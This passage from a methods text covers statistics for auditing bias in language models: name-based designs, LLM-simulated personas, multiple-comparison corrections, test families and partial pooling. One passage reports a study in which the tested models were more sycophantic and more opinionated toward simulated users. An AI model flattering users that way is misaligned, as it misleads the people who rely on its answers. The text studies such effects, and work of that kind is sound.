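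For each request, the researchers drew two names at random from each group and generated a response for each name. This gives four comparisons between any two groups. Because these comparisons reuse the same four responses, averaging them reduces the randomness from single responses only about as much as averaging two separate pairs would.

GPT-4o served as the judge model. It saw the request and two responses without knowing which group had received which, and had to choose among three answers:

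- giving the first response to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype
- the reverse would be a harmful stereotype
- neither would be

It judged each pair in both orders. The final score is the rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of reversed ones. The subtraction is necessary because responses vary by chance. A model asked for "ece" projects may suggest either early childhood education or electrical engineering. If it picks at random for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will have the reverse, so the net score is correctly zero.

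On a random sample of requests, the net score for gender was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was highest for writing stories, where GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2 percent and the other models stayed below 1 percent. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in the quality of responses. These models are now old, and the scores depend on the judge, GPT-4o, whose ratings are most reliable for gender. When people rated about 50 pairs for each comparison, their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at .86 for gender, .67 for Black and White names, and .34 for Hispanic and White names.

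### How names and requests enter the uncertainty

Eloundou and colleagues calculated 95 percent intervals from the t distribution and described no separate term for names. Since they drew a new name for each request, these intervals account for random variation in which of the 15 names a request received, but not for the choice of those 15. If net scores varied between names of the same gender with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, that choice would add a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/15), or about 0.018 points, regardless of the number of requests.

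Treating the names as fixed is defensible in this study. Each of the 30 names belongs to over 500,000 people born in the US in that period, so a result about exactly these names concerns at least 15 million people. It provides little evidence about people with rare names.

The large sample of requests matters because small changes in wording can alter the effect of a name. When asked for "5 simple projects for ece", ChatGPT gave Ashley and Anthony different suggestions. Changing "5" to "some" removed the difference. Eloundou and colleagues treat the requests as independent draws, although one person may have written several of them. They also send the same request under every name, so the study cannot detect differences that arise because men and women write differently or ask about different things.

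### What a handful of names can support

An auditor who uses one name per group cannot distinguish an effect of the group from an effect of the name. With a few names per group, only large gaps can be significant. The table takes the standard deviation between names, 0.10 points, from the running example and ignores all other sources of error. The last column applies to a test that shuffles the names between two groups.

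| Names per group | Standard error from names | Smallest significant gap | Smallest possible p-value from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.43 | .33 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.23 | .10 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.15 | .008 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.06 | below .001 |

With only three names per group, shuffling the names between groups can never give a significant result, because there are only 20 ways to divide six names into two groups of three. An auditor with so few names can still report how the model treats each one, but should not present the result as a finding about the groups.

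A long list can also contain fewer independent names than it appears to. The 40 names for Black women in OpenAI's study include Lakeisha, Lakesha, Lakeshia and Lakisha. If a model responds to all four alike, they provide little more information than one name would.

A single name can have its own associations. When asked for a couplet, one model wrote about friendship for a user called Meredith and about bananas for a user called Chiquita, which is also a banana brand. GPT-4o rated the pair 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning an almost certain racial stereotype, while the human average was 0.40. In a mixed model, the random intercept for the name would absorb such name-specific effects if the sample contained enough other names.

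### What a name signals

A random effect cannot correct for a property that most names in a group share. If group A's names are rarer than the reference group's, and language models respond differently to rare names, then rarity shifts the estimated difference between the groups. Adding more names of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this problem.

Names also signal several things at once. Abeliuk and colleagues, who studied Chilean names, note that the name María Quispe suggests both an ethnicity and a social class. They recommend interpreting a name's effect as a response to everything the name signals, and using other cues to study a single attribute. An auditor could also add each name's frequency and typical social class to the mixed model as fixed effects. This works only if the groups being compared overlap in frequency and class. If every name in one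 ethnic group is rare and every name in the reference group is common, no regression can separate the effect of rarity from that of ethnicity.

Eloundou and colleagues also tried stating the user's gender directly, with profiles such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." Across 12 tasks, the scores from these statements correlated at .98 with the scores from names, which supports reading the name results as effects of gender. But some of the agreement may arise because open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, leave more room for any cue to change the response.

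They also found that harmful gender stereotypes were most frequent for White-sounding names and least frequent for Asian-sounding ones. The models may treat these groups differently, or they may be less able to tell the gender of names such as Jin or Lin. A design that uses only names cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why a thousand personas are not a thousand people

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to play the participants. They write or generate a profile with an age, a job and some opinions, and tell the model to answer as that person. A thousand profiles yield a thousand sets of answers, but they all come from one model, so the standard error should not be calculated as if they came from a thousand people.

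All the answers come from the same model, however, and share its errors. The average of the simulated answers has three parts:

average = true average for people + shared error of the simulator + sampling error

Adding personas reduces only the sampling error. Suppose people's answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and simulators typically miss the true average by 5 points. With 1,000 personas, the sampling error is 0.6 points, but the total error is still about 5 points, the same as with a random sample of 16 real people. It would still be about 5 points with a million personas. This simulator error, which all the personas share, is separate from the shared error in Helm and Priebe's experiment, where simulated shoppers leaned the same way because they read the same paraphrases.

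Kirk and colleagues measured how far simulated users differ from real ones. They gave GPT-4o the profile of each participant, including the person's own description of their values, and had it repeat the experiment in that role. The simulation recovered the average ranking of the four models almost perfectly. That is a fairly easy test, since there are only four models to rank. It did much worse at predicting individuals:

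| | Picked the participant's favorite model | Agreement with the participant's full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The last row compares each person's ranking with the ratings they gave the same conversations, so it measures how consistent people are with themselves. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it judged different material, which explains some of its lower agreement.

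One error the personas shared was a preference for the model listed first. When GPT-4o held the conversations, it ranked the first model listed as best 44.9 percent of the time and the last only 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 24.1 and 28.6 percent for people. If the same model had always come first, all the personas would have favored it, and adding more personas would only have made the false result look more certain. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by randomizing the order, but auditors can do this only for errors that someone has anticipated.

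The simulated users were also far more alike than the real ones, particularly when they talked about their emotional wellbeing. This makes standard errors too small even without the shared error. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and the personas' answers have one of 10, a confidence interval calculated from the personas will be half as wide as one from the same number of people.

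The tested models also behaved differently with simulated users, which matters even more for an audit. Their responses were 0.41 points more sycophantic on a 10-point scale and 1.25 points more opinionated. The simulated users were polite and wordy, and they chose general policy debates such as universal basic income, whereas real people also brought up abortion and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. An audit that relied on these personas would have missed some of the conversations where bias is most likely to matter.

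GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple method, so newer simulators may come closer to real people. Using several simulators helps to the extent that their errors differ. With five simulators whose errors were independent, the shared error in the example would fall from 5 points to 2.2, but models trained on similar text probably make similar mistakes. The auditor can estimate the shared error directly by asking real people the same questions, and even a sample of 100 would give an estimate accurate to within about 4 points.

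## Controlling false discoveries across many tests

Even when a mixed model gives the auditor in the running example a correct p-value for every contrast, 400 tests produce many false positives. Suppose 40 of the contrasts have true gaps of about 0.12 points, which gives each test 80 percent power with the earlier standard error of 0.043 points, and the other 360 have no gap. Testing each contrast at the .05 level should find 32 of the 40 real differences and produce 360 × .05 = 18 false positives. So 18 of the 50 significant results, or 36 percent, would be false, and the auditor could not tell which ones.

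An auditor can limit such errors by controlling one of two rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family, the set of tests over which the auditor controls errors together. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced the second rate because a few errors among many correct findings often do little harm. If no difference is real, every significant result is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is usually lower, so a method that controls only that rate can be less strict.

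### Four corrections applied to ten p-values

In an example family of ten contrasts, seven have p-values below .05 before correction. The table shows the p-values in order, with each method's threshold for each rank. Bonferroni's threshold is .005 in every row.

| Rank | p-value | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .0002 | .0050 | .005 | .0017 |
| 2 | .001 | .0056 | .010 | .0034 |
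| 3 | .004 | .0063 | .015 | .0051 |
| 4 | .012 | .0071 | .020 | .0068 |
| 5 | .018 | .0083 | .025 | .0085 |
| 6 | .024 | .0100 | .030 | .0102 |
| 7 | .041 | .0125 | .035 | .0119 |
| 8 | .09 | .0167 | .040 | .0137 |
| 9 | .3 | .0250 | .045 | .0154 |
| 10 | .7 | .0500 | .050 | .0171 |
| Results kept | 7 uncorrected | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The Bonferroni correction divides .05 by the number of tests, here 10, and keeps the three results with p-values of at most .005. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give a short proof that this limits the probability of any false positive to .05. Each true null hypothesis has at most a .005 probability of producing a p-value that low. The probability that at least one does so cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is at most 10 × .005 = .05. The proof holds even if the tests are not independent.

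Holm's method (1979) goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with .05 divided by the number of tests left, and stops at the first one that fails. The fourth p-value here, .012, is above .05/7, so Holm also keeps three results. If it had been .007, only Holm would have kept it. The family-wise error rate still stays at or below 5 percent. Suppose four of the ten null hypotheses are true. At most six real differences can come before the first of these four, so its threshold is at most .05/4, the Bonferroni threshold for four tests. Holm is the better default because it never keeps fewer results than Bonferroni and needs no further assumptions.

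The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with a threshold of *iq*/*m*, where *q* is the target false discovery rate, here 5 percent. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values. Here that p-value is .024, so the auditor keeps six results. The procedure can keep a result even if its p-value is above its own threshold. For example, with two tests and p-values of .040 and .045, it keeps both, although the threshold for the smaller one is .025.

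The choice between the Bonferroni correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can decide whether a study's main claim is statistically significant. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial's report had claimed lower mortality with one of the treatments (p = .0095), but mortality was one of 15 comparisons of events after treatment began. With Bonferroni, three of the 15 are significant, and mortality is not among them. Benjamini-Hochberg adds mortality as a fourth.

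### Why the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works

If an auditor declares every p-value up to some cutoff significant, the expected number of false positives is at most the cutoff times the number of tests. Dividing that product by the number of significant results gives a rough upper estimate of the false share. For a cutoff of .024 in the table, the estimate is 10 × .024 / 6 = 4 percent. For .041, it is 10 × .041 / 7 = 5.9 percent, which is above *q*. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure is equivalent to choosing the cutoff that gives the most significant results while keeping this estimate at or below *q*.

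This estimate is not yet a proof, because the auditor chooses the cutoff after seeing the data. If the tests are independent, the proof can consider one true null hypothesis at a time. The other p-values determine the total number of significant results, *k*, that there will be if this test is significant. The test is significant if its p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, which has probability *kq*/*m*, and it then adds 1/*k* to the share of significant results that are false. The expected addition is (1/*k*) × (*kq*/*m*) = *q*/*m*, whatever *k* is. Summing over the *m*₀ true null hypotheses gives a false discovery rate of *m*₀*q*/*m*, which is at most *q*.

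In the audit of 400 contrasts, *m*₀/*m* is 360/400, so a target of 5 percent gives an actual rate of 4.5 percent. The next table shows each method's average results if the tests were independent.

| Method | Approximate cutoff | Real differences found, of 40 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | .05 | 32 | 18 |
| Bonferroni | .000125 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | .002 | 16 | 0.7 |
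| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | .006 | 21 | 2 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli at 5% | .0001 | 6 | 0.04 |

Bonferroni detects 6 of the 40 real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5 percent detects more than twice as many, but about half of audits like this one would then contain at least one false positive.

### Contrasts that depend on each other

The contrasts in an audit are correlated. Within one model and task, all five contrasts use the same reference group, so if the 20 reference names happen to score low, all five other groups look favored. When each group contributes equally to the noise, any two of these contrasts have a correlation of .5. The same names also appear in every task and model, so an unusual set of names can shift many of the 400 contrasts together.

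Related models add more dependence. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs among 18 language models from six families and found that models failed on the same questions more often than the difficulty of the questions would explain. If the same is true of reactions to names, a gap that appears in all eight models is weaker evidence than eight independent results.

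Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any dependence between the tests. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this condition requires that a higher result on a test whose null hypothesis is true never makes high results on the other tests less likely. One-sided comparisons of several groups with a shared reference meet this condition in the usual normal model.

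Most audits use two-sided tests because a gap in either direction matters, and Benjamini and Yekutieli left the general case of two-sided tests open. Comparing every pair of groups also breaks their condition, because a chance high score for group B lowers A − B and raises B − C. In simulations they cite, the procedure still controlled the false discovery rate for pairwise comparisons. The procedure is therefore a reasonable choice for an audit like the running example, although the proof does not fully cover that case.

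The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the tests. It divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.93 for ten tests and 6.57 for 400. In the list of ten p-values, it keeps three results instead of six. *A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses* (2019) describes it as very conservative in most settings. With 400 tests, its thresholds for the six smallest p-values are lower than Bonferroni's, so an auditor who expects only a handful of findings would do better with Holm. The theorem behind the procedure also implies that ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg at 5 percent can never have a false discovery rate above 33 percent with 400 tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that the dependence that produces this worst case is bizarre and rare in practice.

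Dependence between tests matters even when the false discovery rate is controlled on average. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which all the null hypotheses are true and all the p-values are identical. At a target of 5 percent, 19 studies in 20 would find nothing, and one would declare every test significant. The false discovery rate is exactly 5 percent, but every finding in that one study is false. An audit that uses one set of names throughout has a milder version of this problem.

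Westfall and Young's resampling methods account for the actual dependence among tests. The auditor creates many artificial datasets with no group differences, recalculates all the contrasts in each, and records the largest, measured in standard errors. A contrast in the real data is significant if it exceeds 95 percent of these maximums. When contrasts are correlated, the maximums are smaller and the threshold is less strict than Bonferroni's. The auditor can simulate these datasets from the fitted mixed model, since shuffling names between groups would leave out the variation between prompts.

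Accounting for the correlation between tests often gains little. For five contrasts with correlations of .5, the threshold is about 2.51 standard errors, compared with 2.58 under Bonferroni. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite a study of mice that compared six solutions with one control. Resampling kept three results, as Holm would have, and Benjamini-Hochberg kept four.

### Choosing the family

The choice of family can matter more than the choice of method. For the running example, these are the obvious candidates:

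| Family | Tests per family | Families | Bonferroni threshold | Expected families with a false positive if no difference is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model on one task | 5 | 80 | .01 | at most 4 |
| One task, all models | 40 | 10 | .00125 | at most 0.5 |
| One model, all tasks | 50 | 8 | .001 | at most 0.4 |
| Whole audit | 400 | 1 | .000125 | at most 0.05 |

A contrast with a p-value of .0005 is significant in three of these rows and not in the fourth. Critics of correction argue that the choice of family is arbitrary, since a family could just as well include every test in a researcher's career. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that the choice is somewhat subjective but no more arbitrary than choosing a sample size or the .05 level. A workable rule for audits is to include in the family every test that could have supported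 the auditor's claim. The family is M1's 50 tests if the claim is "model M1 treats some group differently on some task", and all 400 tests if it is "at least one of these eight products discriminates".

Splitting a family of tests can increase or decrease the number of significant results. Suppose the ten p-values above come from two models with five contrasts each, and the five smallest belong to M1. With Holm's method, three results are significant when all ten tests form one family. When each model has its own family, all five of M1's results are significant and none of M2's are. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the same split reduces the number of significant results from six to five, because M2's contrast with a p-value of .024 is no longer significant. It was significant in the single family only because M1's small p-values raised the threshold for every result ranked after them.

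Needleman and colleagues (1979) compared children with higher and lower lead levels in their shed teeth on 35 measures, grouped into three families: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and verbal processing with reaction times. Critics objected that they had corrected for multiple tests within each family and not across all three. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that this choice matters for a method that controls the family-wise error rate, which finds six harmful effects with separate families and only two with a single family. Their preferred procedure finds nine either way.

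The false discovery rate can change depending on whether it is averaged across families of tests or calculated from all findings pooled together. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, describe 40 families, of which 36 have one correct finding each and four have ten findings each, half of them false. The average share of false findings per family is 5 percent, but 20 of the 76 pooled findings are false, or 26 percent. In their reverse example, 5 percent of all findings are false, but the average share per family is 25 percent.

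Efron (2008) showed that pooling families of tests can hide real effects in families that have many and create false ones in families that have few. Both problems appear in the running example if two of the eight models have 20 real gaps each and the other six have none. If the tests are independent, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 400 contrasts together finds about 16 of the 40 real gaps, with a 46 percent chance of at least one false finding among the six models without gaps. Applying it to each model separately finds about 25 and lowers that chance to 26 percent. Treating each model's tests as a separate family is therefore better when an audit's readers want to know about particular products.

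Pooling can also lead to many errors when the auditor summarizes the findings by model. Suppose the pooled procedure gives 40 findings. Two models account for 38 of them, all correct, and two other models have one false finding each. Only 5 percent of the findings are false, but the summary "four models discriminate" is wrong about half of the models it names. Geneticists face the same problem when they test many gene variants against many traits and then list the variants linked to at least one trait. *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries* shows that pooled control does not limit the errors in such a list.

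Anyone who chooses the family after seeing the results can often determine the audit's conclusion. A vendor who wants its product to look fair could add tasks where no gap is likely, which would lower the threshold for every other contrast. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, an auditor who wants more findings could add contrasts that are certain to be significant, such as strong applications against weak ones. Adding ten of these to the list of ten p-values would raise the threshold for .041 from .035 to .0425, making it significant. Pawitan and Sjölander point out that a researcher can also avoid correcting by splitting the results into several papers. Lin therefore asks researchers to decide how they will handle multiple tests before they see the results, and to report the plan.

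### One primary test

An auditor can also name one contrast in advance as the primary test and judge it at the full .05 level. The auditor then corrects the other, secondary contrasts as a separate family or labels them exploratory. Drug trials commonly work this way. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance asks companies to set out any adjustment in the analysis plan or explain why none is needed.

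Pawitan and Sjölander give the example of a cancer drug trial with ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, .007, is for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well patients function. Bonferroni correction raises it to .07, which is no longer significant. If the researchers had named the index as primary beforehand, even without a particular reason, they could have used the .007. A second team that received only the data on this index could also report a significant result, but it should correct as well if the first team had picked out the index because it looked promising.

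This seems paradoxical because the data are the same in each case. Pawitan and Sjölander explain it by separating two uses of a p-value. A p-value needs no correction when it describes how badly one dataset fits one null hypothesis, but when researchers use it to limit errors over repeated studies, it depends on what they would have done with other data, including which result they would have reported.

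A primary test suits an audit that investigates a specific complaint, such as that a screening tool underrates group B for nursing posts. It suits a broad survey less well because the auditor seldom knows in advance where a gap will appear. Benjamini and Yekutieli observe that the advertised advantages of a new drug often come mainly from the secondary outcomes, and an audit's headline finding could just as easily come from a secondary contrast.

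### Testing in stages

A hierarchical procedure first tests whether a group of contrasts contains any difference, and tests the individual contrasts only if it finds one. *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology* (Yekutieli, 2008) arranges the hypotheses as a tree. According to RDocumentation, a library of software manuals, the auditor applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the top level, then to each family below a significant result, and so on down the tree.

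For the two models from before, the auditor first computes one overall p-value per model with Simes's method, which multiplies each of the model's five p-values by five, divides it by its rank, and takes the smallest result. This gives .001 for M1 and .10 for M2. Only M1 passes, and all five of its contrasts are then significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor never tests M2's contrasts separately, so the one with a p-value of .024 cannot count as a finding. The results of the two stages are also consistent, because no model has a significant contrast without a significant overall difference.

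According to RDocumentation, the error rate for the whole tree is typically about three times the rate within each family, so an auditor who wants 5 percent overall should use about 1.7 percent in each family. Lynch and Guo (2016) note in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* that Yekutieli proved the guarantee only for independent tests. This is a serious limitation for audits, because a model's overall test uses the same scores as its individual contrasts, so the two cannot be independent.

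Lynch and Guo offer a version that is valid under positive dependence. Suppose the running example has an overall test for each of the 80 combinations of model and task, and ten of them are significant. The threshold for an overall test is then .0016, a quarter of the .00625 that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would use for those 80 tests alone. But significant overall tests count as findings, which raises the threshold for the individual contrasts. With 15 significant contrasts, that threshold is .0031, compared with .0019 if the auditor had tested only the 400 contrasts. The method works best when the real gaps cluster in a few models and tasks, so that the overall tests are strong enough to pass their stricter threshold.

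Researchers often use an informal version of staged testing that is much less safe: they look for promising families and then correct only within those. Benjamini and Bogomolov calculated the effect of this when there are no real differences and a researcher selects every family containing at least one p-value below .05, then applies Bonferroni at 5 percent within each. With 100 families of ten tests, an average of 12 percent of the selected families contain a false positive. With families of two tests, the figure is 51 percent.

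For the families of five in the running example, it would be about 22 percent. Benjamini and Bogomolov correct this by multiplying the error rate by the share of families selected. If the auditor selects 18 of 80, each should be tested at 5 × 18/80 = 1.1 percent, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold from .01 to about .002. Their basic theorem assumes independent families, so it too applies only approximately when families share names.

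### Rothman's objection

Some researchers reject routine correction. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that correction prevents false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. He also objected to its theoretical basis, the "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for everything observed. Science assumes that nature follows regular laws, so he thought researchers should follow up surprising results and accept that some leads will be wrong.

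Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, agreed that concern about multiple comparisons is unwarranted. They said critics judged a finding by its context rather than by the methods that produced it. They later replied to a critic that describing data requires no adjustment.

Frane answers Rothman's main arguments against correction. Correction does not assume that all the null hypotheses are true, since just two true ones raise the chance of at least one false positive from 5 to 9.75 percent. Bonferroni and similar methods also support a conclusion about each individual test, not only the conclusion that some difference exists somewhere. Frane accepts that correction reduces power but argues that the remedy is a larger sample. Results that fail to reach significance after correction can still be worth following up.

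Reporting confidence intervals instead of p-values does not avoid the multiple-comparisons problem. If all the true differences in an audit of 400 comparisons were zero, about 20 of the 95 percent intervals would still exclude zero, and readers would notice those 20. Savitz and Olshan's argument against correction holds best for an audit that publishes every estimate and singles out none. Once the auditor or a journalist picks the most striking contrast, the analysis needs to account for that selection, either by correcting for multiple comparisons or by pulling the estimates toward their common mean.

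Rothman is right that both kinds of error do harm, but his advice worked poorly in genetics, where there were too many possible leads. Pawitan and Sjölander recall that from the 1980s to the early 2000s, researchers tested selected genes for links to complex diseases, and few findings replicated. When technology made it possible to test a million variants at once, the field adopted a threshold of .00000005, which is .05 divided by a million. Even there, researchers usually correct for each trait separately. A large audit is more like a genetic search than a study of a few suspected causes of disease, because an auditor can add contrasts with almost no effort.

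### Screening and accusation

How serious an error is depends on what the auditor will do with the findings. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the false discovery rate for screening, where researchers look for candidates to study further and can tolerate a few false leads. Controlling the family-wise error rate suits a decision that a single false positive could make wrong, such as their example of choosing one treatment from several that appear to beat the standard.

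A screening audit could use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10 percent. In the running example, it would give about 23 leads, about two of them false. The auditor could then retest those 23 on new names and prompts, using Holm's procedure. If the second audit were no more precise than the first, each real gap would have only about a 40 percent chance of passing Holm's strictest threshold. With four times as many names and prompts, that chance would exceed 99 percent. The larger sample is practical because the auditor needs it for only 23 of the 400 contrasts.

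A public accusation against a named company needs stronger evidence than a place on a Benjamini-Hochberg list. The 5 percent false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole. In the running example, the average chance of a finding being false is 4.5 percent across the list, but it is about 14 percent for a finding just below the cutoff. An auditor planning an accusation should control the family-wise error rate over all the accusations the audit could have led to. That means 400 tests if the auditor searched eight companies' models and would have named whichever looked worst, but it may mean only one test for a regulator investigating a single complaint.

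Missing real gaps also harms people. In the example, Bonferroni misses 34 of the 40 real gaps, and an employer that relied on such an audit would go on using tools that treat some applicants unfairly. Strict correction protects the accused company from false findings but makes unfair treatment of applicants harder to detect. It is therefore a poor basis for declaring a model fair, particularly when the company that sells the model also chose the correction.

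### Corrections cannot repair wrong p-values

All of these methods assume that a true null hypothesis produces a p-value below .05 at most 5 percent of the time, a p-value below .01 at most 1 percent of the time, and so on. The proof of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses this assumption when it sets the probability of a p-value up to *kq*/*m* to *kq*/*m*. An auditor who treats all responses as independent violates the assumption, and Lin lists this mistake among the common failures of research on language models.

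If none of the 400 differences in an audit were real, the naive standard errors from earlier would still produce about 45 false positives after a Bonferroni correction, about 75 after the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, and about 128 after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With correct p-values and independent tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would produce no false positives in 95 percent of such audits.

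## Shrinking many estimates toward each other

The corrections in the previous section change which contrasts count as findings but don't change the estimates. The estimates an auditor singles out for being large tend to be too large. Partial pooling addresses this by estimating all the contrasts together and pulling each estimate toward the average.

### Why the largest estimates tend to be too large

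Each estimate is a true gap plus an error. The most extreme of 400 estimates usually combines a fairly large true gap with an error in the same direction. In the running example, the standard error of a contrast is 0.043 points. If every true gap were zero and the errors were independent, the most extreme estimate would typically lie about 0.14 points from zero. If the true gaps varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the most extreme estimate would lie about 0.21 points from zero, but the true gap behind it would average only 0.12.

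Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two ways a significant result can mislead. In a Type S error, the estimate has the wrong sign, so an audit might report that a model favors group A when it actually favors the reference group. In a Type M error, the magnitude is wrong. Gelman and Carlin measure this with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. For one contrast in the running example, tested at the .05 level:

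| True gap | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 10% | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| 0.05 | 21% | 0.4% | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 0.12 | 80% | almost none | 0.14 | 1.1 |

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the exaggeration worse, because only larger estimates can pass a stricter threshold. With a Bonferroni correction for 400 tests, an estimate has to be at least 0.165 points to pass. In the earlier example with 40 true gaps of 0.12 points, about six would pass, and their estimates would average 0.19.

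Gelman and Carlin apply their method to a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56 percent of the time and other parents 48 percent (p = .015). Earlier research on births suggests that any true difference is well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey this size would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time and exaggerate the difference eightfold on average. The calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be inflated.

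Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, doubt that Type S and Type M error calculations help researchers design studies or interpret results, and prefer to adjust inflated estimates directly. Gelman himself wrote in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he would not typically use them, because he avoids summarizing results by their significance. An auditor with many contrasts can adjust the estimates by partial pooling.

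### How partial pooling works

Suppose the true gaps vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and each estimate y is a true gap plus an independent error with variance s². The auditor predicts the true gap by moving y toward the mean and keeping a fraction b of the distance:

prediction = μ + b(y − μ)

This prediction misses a share 1 − b of the true gap's distance from the mean, and it retains a share b of the error in y. Its average squared error is therefore

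(1 − b)²τ² + b²s²

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives −2(1 − b)τ² + 2bs² = 0, so the best fraction to keep is

b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Precise estimates barely move, while noisy ones move most of the way to the mean. If the gaps and errors are normally distributed, the prediction is also the posterior mean, which is the average of the true gap's possible values, weighted by their probability given the data. The posterior standard deviation, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is s√b.

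Suppose the true gaps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and one gap is estimated at 0.12 points with a standard error of 0.043. The fraction to keep is 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.043²) = 0.57, so the estimate shrinks to about 0.07. Its standard deviation is 0.033, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.13. With twice the standard error, the same estimate would shrink to 0.03.

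An auditor can estimate μ and τ from the 400 contrasts, an approach called empirical Bayes. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.066, their variance is 0.0044. Subtracting the squared standard error, 0.0018, leaves about 0.0025, so τ is about 0.05. A fully Bayesian analysis instead gives μ and τ prior distributions and averages over the values that fit the data.

The mixed model from the earlier section does not shrink the contrasts, because it treats groups and language models as fixed effects. To shrink them, the auditor has to treat the contrasts as random effects.

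### Can pooling replace correction?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that researchers who pool their estimates seldom need a correction. Corrections protect against finding an effect where the true effect is exactly zero. Gelman and colleagues think true effects of exactly zero are rare in social science, and they worry more about getting the sign or size of an effect wrong. A Bonferroni correction widens every interval without moving the estimates, whereas pooling moves the estimates closer together.

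Pooling makes significant results rarer because it shrinks an estimate by a factor of b but its standard deviation by only √b. The table shows the effect on an estimate of 0.12 in the running example. The last column shows how far from zero an estimate must be, in original standard errors, for its pooled 95 percent interval to exclude zero.

| Standard deviation of true gaps | Fraction kept | 0.12 becomes | Standard errors needed |
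|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 0.02 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 0.07 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 84% | 0.10 | 2.1 |

A Bonferroni correction for 400 tests requires the estimated gap in every row to exceed 3.8 standard errors. With pooling, the threshold depends on how much the true gaps vary and not directly on the number of tests.

Gelman and colleagues tested the idea on experiments in eight schools that coached students for the SAT, a US college admission test. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. Pooling narrowed the range to between 5 and 11 points. They then simulated similar experiments in which the true gains varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, and compared every pair of schools. Without pooling, 47 percent of the simulations had at least one significant difference, and 63 percent of the significant differences had the right sign. With pooling,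 5 percent had at least one, and 89 percent of the significant differences had the right sign.

Pooling can also reveal effects that a correction would miss. Gelman and colleagues reanalyzed data from a program for premature and underweight infants at eight sites, separating the lighter babies from the heavier ones. Four of the Bonferroni-corrected intervals included zero, while none of the pooled intervals came close. Results across the sites broadly showed a benefit, so pooling pulled the noisy estimates toward a clearly positive mean.

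They accept that a classical correction is reasonable when the true effects are nearly zero, as in the study of attractive parents. They count about 20 comparisons its author could have made, and a Bonferroni correction for that many tests would make the result nonsignificant.

### When pooling misleads

Simple pooling assumes that the effects are exchangeable, meaning that the researcher has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect any one effect to be larger than another. This assumption is doubtful for the 400 contrasts in the running example because they cover different groups, tasks and models. Gelman and colleagues say they would not treat 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as exchangeable.

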